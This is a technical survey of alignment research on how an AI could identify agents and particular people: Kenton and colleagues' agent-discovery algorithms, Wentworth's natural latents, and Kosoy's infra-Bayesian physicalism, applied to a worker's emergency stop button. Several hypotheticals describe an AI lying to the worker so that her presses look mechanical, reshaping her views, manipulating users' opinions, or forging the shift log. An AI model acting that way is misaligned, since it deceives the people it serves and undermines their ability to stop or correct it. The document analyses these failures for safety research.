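*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues against definitions of an agent that consider only what a system actually does, including the comparison of agents with devices. Its example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideally placed to stop the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The paper also objects that a single yes-or-no choice can already be described so briefly that describing it by a goal cannot be shorter, which is a serious problem if the choice is whether to press a button.

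They define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One can test this by changing those effects and observing whether the policy changes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition under the name "functional agency", which makes no claim about consciousness.

Kenton and colleagues state the definition exactly by adding a second layer to the causal graph. Every ordinary variable V gets a mechanism variable Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its causes. In an ordinary causal model, the mechanisms are fixed and do not influence each other. Here, arrows can run between them, and the researchers use those arrows to identify agents.

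Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D), but there is ice, so its position (X) matches its decision with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese. If it tries to go right, its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

so going left gives it 0.30. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so bad that p drops to 0.25. The mouse's policy D̃ therefore responds to both Ũ, which includes the placing of the cheese, and X̃, which includes the ice.

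This works only if the mouse can find out about the changes. Carrying the mouse to the right-hand square once is an ordinary intervention on X and gives it no chance to adapt. A mechanism intervention changes the ice or where the cheese is placed in every round, so the mouse can learn from earlier rounds before the experimenter measures its policy.

### From experiments to a map of agents

The mouse responds to the ice only because the ice affects its chances of getting cheese, so an arrow between mechanisms does not by itself show what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues separate means from ends with two further experiments. Suppose W̃ affects Ṽ. The experimenter first cuts W off from everything it affects and checks whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. If it does, W matters for its own sake. The experimenter then cuts V off from everything it affects. If Ṽ now stops responding, V was adapting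 for the sake of its consequences. The arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if both results hold.

If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring about where it is and about the ice, so the arrow from X̃ is not terminal. The arrow from Ũ is terminal because the mouse cares about the cheese even though the cheese leads to nothing else.

The first algorithm draws the whole graph. It takes each pair of variables, mechanisms included, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. It then runs the cutting experiments to find the terminal arrows. The second algorithm reads the graph:

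- If a terminal arrow points to the mechanism of a variable, that variable is a decision.
- If a terminal arrow leaves the mechanism of a variable, that variable is a utility.
- Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

A third algorithm works backwards from a map of agents to the graph of mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two together recover the correct map under five assumptions:

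1. Each agent's decisions affect something that it cares about, and its decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy available, given what the others do, whatever the experimenter has changed.
3. An agent always breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms at which terminal arrows end.
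5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find a decision if the model contains something the agent cares about and the agent can respond to the experiments, but they may also label other things as decisions.

### Rewiring Alice's button

Suppose the factory holds fire drills with real smoke. On some days the stop button works normally, so pressing it helps. On other days engineers have rewired it to speed the machinery up, so pressing it does not help. They tell Alice each morning which wiring is in place. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

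| | Pressing helps | Pressing does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses deliberately | 95% | 5% |
| Alice stumbles onto the button | 2% | 2% |
| her hand comes down for either reason | 95.1% | 6.9% |

Changing the wiring changes how often Alice deliberately presses the button, but not how often she stumbles. As with the mouse, she stops responding to the wiring if stopping the machinery doesn't affect anybody's safety, and she stops responding to both the wiring and the effect on safety once she knows that the button is disconnected. The algorithms therefore label her press as a decision and people's safety as its utility. Strictly, she breaks the second assumption, because a perfect optimizer would press 100 percent of the time under one wiring and 0 percent under the other. This matters little here because the algorithms only check for a change.

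But the AI can see only the hand. If its model has a variable for the hand and none for the intention behind it, the hand's movements change with the wiring, so the test labels them all "decision", including stumbles. On days when pressing does not help, stumbles alone cause more than a quarter of the presses (0.019 / 0.069). The test classifies kinds of movement, so even after a perfect result, the AI still has to work out which kind it has just seen.

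It would probably also count Davidson's unnerved climber as having let go on purpose. If a second rope had held the other man, letting go would not have freed the climber from any weight, so the thought of it would not have unnerved him and he would have kept his grip. His slip therefore depends on what letting go would do, as a decision would, and it serves the same wish to be rid of the weight.

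In case C, the result depends on who controls the robot arm. If the arm pushes Alice's hand down on a fixed schedule, the hand comes down at the same rate under both wirings and the push is not a decision. If the arm's controller also wants to stop the machinery when that helps, the hand might come down 95 percent of the time on good days and 5 percent on bad ones, as in case A. The AI can distinguish the two cases only if its model includes the arm, or the nerve from Alice's brain, and it can hold one of these fixed while it varies the other.

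In Case D, the test's result depends on the condition "if suitably informed", which Kenton and colleagues use when they explain why people pass the test. If the engineers tell Alice the truth in the drills, her press counts as a decision, even on the later day when the AI shows her a false fire, because the test concerns how she responds to what she knows. If the AI passes on the engineers' message and always claims that pressing helps, she presses 95 percent of the time under both wirings and looks like a device. The AI could therefore produce evidence that she makes no decisions by lying to her consistently. An outsider could detect the lie by running the drills both ways and comparing the results, but would need a channel to Alice that the AI doesn't control.

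### Agents without names

Even if every label is right, the map will show several agents, and none of them will be marked "Alice". Bob, the impostor and the copy in case E all adapt to the wiring as well as she does.

The rule for grouping decisions makes this worse because it joins decisions that serve the same utility variable. If Alice and Bob both press buttons for the sake of one variable called "safety of the hall", the algorithm merges them into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues found this problem in CIRL, where the human and the robot share a reward, so the second algorithm attributes all their decisions to one agent. They hope to correct this by considering what each decision-maker can remember of earlier decisions. As it stands, the method becomes less able to distinguish an AI from Alice as the AI shares her goals more completely.

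The method can also miss Alice. Suppose she never touches the button and only grades the AI's work. The AI's work affects her utility and her grade affects the AI's, but within one round her grade doesn't affect anything she cares about. Kenton and colleagues show that in a game with this structure, the algorithm treats such a player's decision as a chance variable. It would therefore fail to identify a supervisor as an agent if she influences the AI only through rewards, even though her grades are deliberate and the AI's behavior depends on them.

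In case F, the test is more helpful when applied to the AI. The reshaped Alice still adapts, so she still counts as an agent, now with different aims. But the test can also check whether the AI's policy adapts to how easily she changes her mind. Kenton and colleagues examine a system that recommends content. Tom Everitt and others had suggested that such a system would have no incentive to change its users' opinions if it aimed for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than actual clicks. The mechanism graph shows a gap in this argument. If engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions, and through them the system's policy. The system then adapts to how people can be influenced, which is evidence that it influences them for a purpose. There is the same evidence against an AI that would have shown Alice different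 articles if she were harder to persuade.

### Impossible experiments and fixed habits

A real factory can't rewire its emergency button at random, and the fifth assumption includes arrangements in which pressing the button injures people and Alice believes it will. Ten drills under each wiring would be enough to show that rates of 95 and 5 percent differ, but detecting a change from 2 to 3 percent would take several thousand, and by then Alice would no longer believe the morning announcements. The plain version of the first algorithm also checks each ordered pair of variables under every setting of the remaining ones. With 20 two-valued variables, that means 380 pairs and 262,144 settings for each. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods and suggest using software simulations, where experiments are easier to run, or thought experiments.

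An AI could run the thought experiments in its own world model by predicting what Alice would do if the button worked differently. This avoids the danger, but the prediction is only as good as the AI's understanding of her decisions, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

Another difficulty is that people do a lot without thinking. Suppose Alice has pressed the button at six o'clock every evening for ten years. If the engineers rewire it one afternoon and tell her, she may still press it out of habit. Under the definition, the habit is then a device. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result for a thermostat, which keeps switching the heater on even if someone has converted it to cool the room. They say the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. They say the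 same about a machine-learning system whose training has ended. Alice's habit together with the years in which she formed it could be an agent too. The result therefore depends on how long the experimenter waits, because her habit will not have changed after an hour but probably will have after a month. Most people, however, would say that the six o'clock press was her decision all along, or at least that she was responsible for it.

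A graded measure might suit habits better than a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a numerical one, inspired by the same definition, that works in ordinary causal graphs without mechanism variables. But it may not generalize beyond the circumstances in which it is measured, and those probably don't include an emergency.

### Influence is not the same as control

A possibly simpler method is to skip the map of agents and measure how strongly a person and her surroundings affect each other. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, October 2026) works out how far this method can go, using a ring of 210 cells. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and its neighbors'. Ten cells follow one rule and represent the agent, and the other 200 follow another rule and represent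 the environment.

After 64 steps they flip one cell and compare the next 32 steps with what would have happened otherwise. X is the average share of reachable environment cells that differ after a flip inside the agent, and Y is the share of agent cells that differ after a flip in the environment. For S, which measures how well the agent retains a disturbance, they flip a cell inside the agent while forcing the environment to behave as if nothing had happened. They then combine the three:

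C = S(X + Y).

C was above zero for 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs of rules tested. It was 0.1226 when both regions followed a rule that only compares each cell's two neighbors and has no task. Disturbances crossing a boundary in both directions are therefore weak evidence of an agent behind it.

LuValle and colleagues do prove that successful control needs some such influence. Suppose that a coin toss sets a challenge, that each of its two outcomes requires a different response, and that the only route from the challenge to the response runs through a sensor, a memory and an action. If the response is wrong with probability ε, and ε is below one half, each link in the chain must carry at least

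1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

If a coin toss decides how Alice's button is wired and she responds wrongly 5 percent of the time, every link from the morning announcement to her hand must carry at least 0.71 bits of information about the wiring, whereas a stumble carries none. This minimum doesn't apply if she can predict the wiring or if the same response is right in both cases.

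The converse does not hold. LuValle and colleagues built two controllers with the same error rates in each part, but one did the opposite of what its memory recommended. The controller that followed its memory succeeded in 78.8 percent of trials and the other in 21.2 percent, although every link carried the same amount of information in both. Similarly, a saboteur who presses the button 5 percent of the time when it helps and 95 percent of the time when it doesn't is as informative as Alice. The mechanism graph doesn't distinguish the saboteur from Alice either, because its arrows show that safety matters to both but not that only Alice favors it.

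### Who chooses the variables?

In the ring of cells, the experimenters chose where to put the agent's boundary. For one pair of rules, widening the agent from six cells to twenty changed the balance of influence from mostly inward to mostly outward. LuValle and colleagues caution that this also changed the rules governing some cells, so the result doesn't show the effect of moving the boundary alone.

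Kenton and colleagues' method needs no boundary, but its results depend on which variables are listed. In their example, a workshop builds a thermometer from a designer's blueprint, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the utility if it instead omits the readings. In the same way, Alice's hand became a decision when her intention was missing from the model. The results also depend on the level of detail. A common design for learning programs contains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts rewards. A detailed graph of this design shows two agents with different aims, while a coarser one shows a single agent. A sufficiently detailed graph of Alice's brain might similarly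 contain several agents, none of which is Alice.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize the point. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to its inputs. They argue that nobody can check any of the four without making a prior choice:

- The boundary of a person who is feeling the way with a stick could include the stick or leave it out.
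- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the causal variables, as the thermometer shows.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, unless some principle excludes goals like that.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

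They call such a set of choices a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work.

The argument shows that a verdict depends on choices, but Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. The three people modeling the thermometer disagree about labels, yet each of their maps describes a real event in which somebody chose a blueprint, or a thermometer, to get a certain result. No map shows the thermometer choosing its designer. One could also compare frames by how well they predict behavior, an option Abel and colleagues take from Dennett and leave open.

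However, prediction may not favor the frame that Alice's safety requires. An AI predicting when its machinery will stop can do very well with a variable for her hand, since deliberate presses and stumbles have the same effect on the machinery. It needs a separate variable for her decision only if it has to predict something that depends on the difference, such as whether she will apologize and switch the machinery back on.

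## Human concepts as latent variables in another model (from 2020)

An AI that does not need a variable for Alice's decision may also lack one for Alice herself if its model tracks only molecules. Since 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth has studied how to find things like Alice in a model that has no variable for them, and one of his first examples was a flower.

### Keeping track of one flower

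Wentworth's *Pointing to a Flower* (2020) describes a hypothetical molecule-level simulation of a garden. At the start, a user draws a boundary around one flower. The task is to write code that can later draw a box around the same flower or list the particles in it. The code must work even though the flower moves, blooms, wilts and replaces most of its molecules while similar flowers grow nearby. If the flower has rotted away, the code may return an error.

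The obvious definitions all fail:

| The flower is... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the boundary at the start | most of them leave the flower |
| the space inside the boundary | the flower moves |
| whatever looks like the original | the flower wilts, and other flowers look like it |
| one instance of a recurring pattern | the garden may have no other flowers |
| a connected region of high density | someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water |
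| cells with the flower's DNA | one microscopy technique enlarges a sample and can burst its cells, but it is still the same flower |

Wentworth's own proposal starts from how much the rest of the garden can reveal about the flower. Let X be the variables inside a boundary that extends through time, Y the variables far away, and Z the noisy material in between. The noise wipes out most of the detail in X, so a summary f(X) is enough to predict Y:

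P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The shape of the petals belongs in the summary because it deflects the wind and forms an image in people's eyes, but the arrangement of cells inside the stem does not, because hardly anything outside depends on it.

If the flower moves and the boundary stays where it was, the flower at noon is inside the boundary, but the flower at one o'clock counts as far away. Its cells have kept roughly the same arrangement, so the arrangement at noon is now very informative about something far away, and the summary has to include it. Wentworth therefore defines the flower by a boundary for which the summary is locally minimal, meaning that any small change to the boundary makes the summary longer. He also adds the boundary's complexity to the score, because a boundary that wove around individual particles might otherwise score best.

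Suppose that 10,000 bits cover everything about Alice that affects the rest of the factory in a day, and that her internal structure takes another billion bits to describe. A boundary that follows her to lunch then needs a summary of 10,000 bits, while one that stays around her chair after she leaves needs a summary of more than a billion.

Every group of variables has a Markov blanket, but far fewer boundaries are local minima of this kind. A reader pointed out that a petal's boundary is also a local minimum, so the code might follow the petal instead of the flower. The reply was that the user's first boundary prevents this by enclosing the whole flower, and that this boundary can be rough because the code can look for the nearest minimum. "The north half of the flower" has no such minimum, but "the flower except for one particular cell" probably does, although nobody normally thinks of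 it as an object.

The proposal also relies on uncertainty. If an AI knew the position of every molecule, it could learn nothing new about one part of the garden from another. Wentworth answers that the summary should also cover what would happen under interventions, which make sense even in a deterministic world. He had no working code, and suggested testing the idea on a wave, which also moves and is made of different particles over time.

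### Ghosts and other missing variables

A flower at least exists in the simulation. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) considers things that may exist only in a person's model of the world. It represents the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal graph of variables X and a utility function u, who chooses the action A that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A)],

the expected utility if the person does A.

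Most of the variables in X are latent. People receive light and sound, and infer trees, cars and other people from them. They also care about the latent variables themselves. Someone who wants strangers to be happy is not satisfied if they only look happy. She may also care about people she will never meet and whose happiness she cannot affect, so her behavior gives no evidence that she cares about them.

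Wentworth's formal question is which functions of which variables, if any, in the AI's model or in the world correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. If W stands for the AI's variables and Λ for one of the person's latents, the AI needs a function *g* such that *g*(W) corresponds to Λ. It could then replace Λ with *g*(W) in the utility function. Part of the question is what "corresponds" means. There should be a suitable function for "tree", because trees form a pattern that even an alien could use for prediction. There probably isn't one for "ghost", so an AI that serves someone who wants ghosts to be happy would have no function to use in place of that latent.

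An AI that ignores the question can badly misjudge what people want. Suppose it shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear on the news, but overlook killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people want killings kept out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but they can't predict all the effects. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Wentworth sees a dilemma. If the AI uses the person's model, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the things the person values may be undefined.

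Abram Demski's follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, separated five difficulties that readers had conflated. Three are how to give an AI a compressed pointer to human values, how to infer what people want from behavior that fits many possible wishes, and how to keep the AI from manipulating people. Another is that people cannot evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what it would mean for them to evaluate better. The remaining one is that the AI's model may lack the variables that people's values refer to.

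Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly describing this problem of missing variables, which de Blanc had tried to solve with his translation between models. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as though it were one hidden cause, though many psychologists believe it is a group of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI models all those links and has no single variable for depression. It should not try to convince people that depression has been cured, but it would also do poor work if it went back to people's cruder model.

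Wentworth suggested treating this as translation between two languages. Demski objected that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully rather than use the best one available. He preferred to test whether the person being helped would, by her own beliefs, expect the AI's estimate of the variable to track its true value. Testing whether the AI's estimate matches hers would be a mistake, because the AI could pass by fooling her. People already trust experts this way, as when a patient thinks an excellent psychiatrist can judge her depression better than she can.

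Alice's employer could similarly come to trust the AI to recognize her through a disguise that would fool him. But he would need good reasons for that trust, and he might face a version of the ghost problem. If people are really successions of momentary stages, then the lasting Alice, like a ghost, doesn't exist.

### When one model must contain another's latent

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a latent in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose the designer and the AI each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as Monday's and Tuesday's recordings of the factory. Both models assign the same probabilities to everything the recordings might show, but they may explain the recordings with completely different latents. The designer's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

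The first is mediation, which means that the observations are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. A thermometer can measure it in any part of the container, and distant parts have almost nothing else in common.

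Both conditions usually hold only approximately. Write H(Λ | X) for the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once X is known. The mediation error ε_med is the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the latent is known. The redundancy error ε_red is an upper limit on both H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem says that if a latent M mediates and a latent R is redundant, then

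H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If both errors are zero, M determines R completely. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but one can still calculate R from either, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so M must fix R.

So if the designer's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent the AI might use, provided the AI's latent fully explains the connection between the recordings. The second theorem adds the converse, that among latents that mediate, only natural ones have this guarantee. An AI could use all of Monday's recording as its latent, or all of Tuesday's, since either one mediates trivially. The designer's latent is sure to be a function of whichever one the AI uses only if it can be recovered from each day's recording alone.

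Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. Let M be the coin's bias and R the majority result in the first batch.

- The flips are independent once the bias is known, so ε_med is 0.
- The first batch determines R exactly. The second nearly does, and leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, so ε_red is 0.058.
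- By the theorem, the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, and a coin has a 6 percent chance of being that close to fair. For such coins the majority is nearly random, with up to one bit of uncertainty, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all coins. Keeping the errors of the two batches separate lowers the theorem's limit from 0.12 to 0.058, because the first batch has no error. The exact value is about 0.04.

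*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical account, shows that the number of coin flips matters. Three separate flips have no natural latent. They are independent given the bias, but one flip isn't enough to work out the bias. With two batches of 500 flips, the bias becomes a good approximate natural latent. An AI that sees Alice only briefly each day has the same problem as someone with a single flip, so a latent about her character may need weeks of observations in each batch.

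### Her hand and the shift log

The theorem can be applied to Alice's decision D, which she makes with probability 0.10 in a given hour. The uncertainty about D is 0.47 bits, and seeing her hand leaves 0.045 of them. Suppose that she also writes in a shift log, every hour, whether she decided to stop the machinery, and that one entry in a hundred is wrong at random. The log then leaves 0.056 bits. If the AI has a latent that fully explains why the hand and the log tend to agree, that latent determines Alice's decision to within

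0.045 + 0.056 ≈ 0.10 bits.

So an AI that has to predict both the log and its machinery needs something close to a variable for her decision. In case B, Alice falls onto the button. Her hand comes down, but the log records that she had not decided anything, and the probability of a decision falls to 0.10. If the log records that she did decide, the probability is above 0.99.

The theorem no longer gives a guarantee in case C if a robot arm moves Alice's hand according to a coin toss, because the theorem's limit then exceeds the AI's initial uncertainty. Case D is no different from case A, because Alice has been deceived and sincerely writes that she decided to stop the machinery.

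The theorem also does not show how to find the function that turns the AI's latent into Alice's decision. The latent may contain much more than her decisions. If Alice mentions her falls in the log, the latent has to include those too. The result also depends on the log being accurate, and a capable AI might learn to forge it.

### What lasts, and what a copy shares

Recognizing Alice over a year requires features that show up in separate observations of her. Her face, voice and scars are good candidates, and so is her genome, which is in any hair from her head. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern for a system that changes in random steps. If part of its state stays the same for a long time while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the lasting part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states.

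Much about a person changes slowly, rather than staying fixed or being scrambled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice is equally likely to be for or against overtime in January, and that she still holds the same view in June with probability 0.8. If the latent leaves out her view, the January and June recordings still share 0.28 bits of information, so mediation fails by that amount. If the latent includes her January view, the June recordings leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, so redundancy fails. Slowly changing opinions therefore fit the theory badly, yet an AI would have to know many of them to serve her.

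In case F, where the AI reshapes Alice's views over a year, this makes the pointer stable in a rather unhelpful way. Her face and childhood memories still let the AI identify her. But the views it has changed differ between the start and end of the year, so any latent that links the two leaves them out and holds no record of what the AI did to her.

A copy creates a different problem. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a useful example, a wooden chair with two natural latents. The chair's shape can be recovered at any time, and its position at a given moment can be recovered from any of its parts. Two identical chairs have the same shape, so only position can distinguish them, and only at that moment. Similarly, everything that January's recordings reveal about Alice's face and character could also be recovered from an exact copy of her in June. To tell the original from the copy, the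 AI would have to track her position continuously.

The flower method might treat the original woman and her copy as a single object. If the boundary encloses only the original, the copy counts as far away, and the copy's brain reveals almost everything about the original's. The summary would have to include all that information, whereas a boundary around both women would keep the summary short. Commenters on *Pointing to a Flower* raised similar cases, such as a bacterium that divides and the ship of Theseus, whose old planks are gradually replaced and then reassembled into a second ship. The replies were that several boundaries can qualify, depending on which far-away variables matter, and that a ship reconstructed molecule by molecule would be the same ship. They did not discuss a reconstruction that exists alongside the original.

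An impostor is easier to detect if the AI observes enough beyond appearance, because he may copy Alice's face but not her genome or her memory of a conversation in March. If the AI has only camera images, though, the natural latent could be "looks like Alice". A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised the same difficulty about values, saying that "seems superficially good but is actually bad" may be as natural an abstraction as "good". If so, finding a natural latent near the one you want is not enough, because it may be the wrong one.

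### Do shared latents exist for the things that matter?

The theory has to explain where the two sets of observations come from. If the AI needs two batches of recordings of Alice to find Alice, somebody must already have identified her. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised this objection about dogs. The post defines the general properties of dogs as whatever two large random groups of dogs have in common.

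The reply was that programs that sort items into groups deal with this kind of circularity all the time. They guess which items belong together, estimate what each group is like, reassign the items based on those estimates, and repeat until nothing changes. Each step depends on the other's result, but usually only a few answers satisfy both. The reader also objected that someone has to choose which properties to compare, such as fur or genomes. The reply was that good groups come out much the same whichever properties one uses.

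If this is right, an AI could sort a year of recordings by staff member without being told who anyone is. In a factory with 40 people, picking out the right person would then take only about 5.3 bits of information. Wentworth and Lorell see evidence of something similar in how children learn words. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", so a child who considered them all could never learn the word from examples. Children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the words.

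A more technical weakness is the assumption that both models make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's developers, shows that it is not enough for the predictions to be close in the usual sense. Suppose a line carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the line is broken and the output is noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their models are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, yet the whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent is empty. The two latents differ by a million bits, although both satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

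The post gives a partial fix, which is to construct latents in a standard way so that their values imply similar things about the observations under both models. In this example, the two models' implications agree to within about 100 bits. The post also gives a general limit on the disagreement, but it calls this limit "mediocre", and the limit gets worse as the number of variables grows.

Several commenters doubted that the counterexample was a defect. A neuroscientist may reorganize everything she believes about the brain after reading the few sentences of a decisive paper's abstract. Likewise, a short message that Alice has an identical twin should change how the AI groups a year of recordings. This seems a fair defense of the theory as an account of how minds work, but it is less reassuring for a designer who wants a guarantee. A small difference between the designer's model and the AI's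 could lead the designer and the AI to identify different people.

The largest doubt is whether natural latents exist for the concepts that matter here. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026), written by someone learning the theory, criticizes the theory's developers for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs, coins and trees, and rarely anything like friendship or goodness. It also calls for a more careful distinction between categories and individuals, and proposes working through cases such as dogs in general, one dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. A footnote mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might share no reflective concepts with people.

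Commenters on that post added the examples "chair", which may group objects by what people use them for, and "honesty", which seems to include a judgment that the behavior is good. "Alice" is probably closer to "Fido" than to "honesty", since her body and face leave traces in many places. But whether a press carries her authority when she was deceived into making it, as in case D, depends on a value judgment like the one in "honesty", so two recordings could agree about every movement in the factory without containing the answer.

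### What trained networks contain

A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, which would help a trained network with limited memory. It is also the largest variable that one can recover from any of them, which would help a network that sees different things on different days. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that networks tend to develop similar internal representations, and that researchers can sometimes merge parts of one network into another. This evidence makes shared latents more plausible, but it does not test the two conditions.

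*Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in BERT and ELMo, two early language models, without specifying those categories in advance. It trained a small classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about the models' internal data by sorting the data into subclasses that were not defined beforehand. Some of the subclasses matched familiar categories, including whether a name belonged to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, went beyond the standard labels. The AI in the factory needs more than a category for people, because it has to distinguish one person from another.

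Testing for that would need care. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that exams designed for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. Anybody who can pick Alice out of fifty photographs can also tell that a cardboard cutout of her is not Alice, so an exam designed for people wouldn't test for this. A network could get all fifty photographs right and still mistake the cutout for Alice, and follow instructions that seemed to come from it.

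## Finding the maker and the user among running programs (from 2021)

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher associated with MIRI, proposed that an AI identify people by how they make decisions, since a cardboard cutout may look exactly like Alice but makes no decisions. She treats a person as a program, in the broad sense of a rule that turns perceptions into actions. The AI works out which programs the universe is running, finds those that could have prevented the AI's creation, and serves the one that is causally closest to it.

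### An AI that looks for itself

The theory behind the proposal started from a problem with the bridge rules that link an ordinary learning agent's model of physics to its inputs. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gave the example of somebody throwing a towel over the agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. Because "all pixels are black" is a very short description of an input, the agent needs only a few extra bits to add the claim that a constant of physics changes whenever this happens. It therefore has to take the expanded hypothesis seriously. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because a camera under a towel is a complicated arrangement of matter with no special role in physics.

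Kosoy's AI instead describes the universe without giving itself a special place in it. It knows its own source code, so it looks for places in the modelled universe where that code is running and expects to receive the inputs the code receives there. It can look for other programs the same way, and Alice may be one of them.

### Which programs does a universe run?

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) formalizes this search. Each hypothesis covers both physics and computation by linking a physical state *x* to a list *y* of the outputs of all programs in some finite collection. The AI is unsure about both *x* and *y* because it can't observe everything or run every program.

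"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles uncertainty. A hypothesis contains a set of probability distributions, and the AI plans for the worst of them. A hypothesis can therefore leave a program's output completely open, without assigning even equal probabilities to the possible answers. Kosoy argues that the theory needs this because with ordinary probabilities, almost every program would count as running all the time. For example, we already know what 2 + 2 is, so asking whether the universe is computing it makes sense only if we treat the answer as open.

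*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the idea with 7 × 9. If the physical universe could be exactly as it is whether the answer was 16 or 42, then nobody has ever typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If the universe is compatible only with 63, something in it has done the calculation.

The bridge transform applies this test to all the programs at once. It adds a third item, α, which is a set of output lists that are all compatible with the physical facts. In the simplest case, the rule is

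(y, α, x) is possible if y is in α and the hypothesis allows (y′, x) for every y′ in α.

According to α, a program is running if every list in α gives it the same output. For hypotheses with probabilities, the rule covers every way of replacing output lists with others. In each case, the weights that remain after dropping any replacement outside α must still be ones that the hypothesis allows.

Suppose a universe contains one button and two programs. Program P is Alice's decision about the button, and returns 1 if she presses it and 0 if she waits. Program Q is the decision of a woman who was never born. The hypothesis leaves both outputs open, but under it the button is down exactly when P returns 1.

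| Button | Possible outputs of P and Q | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | (0, 0) or (0, 1) | always 0, so it is running | 0 or 1, so it need not be running |
| down | (1, 0) or (1, 1) | always 1, so it is running | 0 or 1, so it need not be running |

When the button is down, the largest possible α contains both (1, 0) and (1, 1). But the smaller set containing only (1, 0) also satisfies the rule, and under that set Q is running too. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running but can never rule it out. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the universe might reveal small details that depend on further programs.

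The connection between a program and the world is usually noisy. For a single program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that it is not running is at most 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance, which measures how much the program's output changes the probabilities of physical states. Suppose the button goes down 95 percent of the time if Alice's program returns "press", and 1 percent of the time if it returns "wait". Then d is 0.94, and the probability that her program isn't running is at most 0.06. In a factory that contained only the cardboard cutout, the button would behave the same whatever Alice's program returned, so d would be zero and her program might not be running.

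### Goals about programs

De Blanc's agent had a goal about the states of one model and had to translate it when the model changed. Kosoy and Appel instead define goals in terms of facts about programs, namely what they return and which are running. One hypothesis may describe the universe in atoms and another in quantum fields, but both refer to the same programs, so the same goal applies under either.

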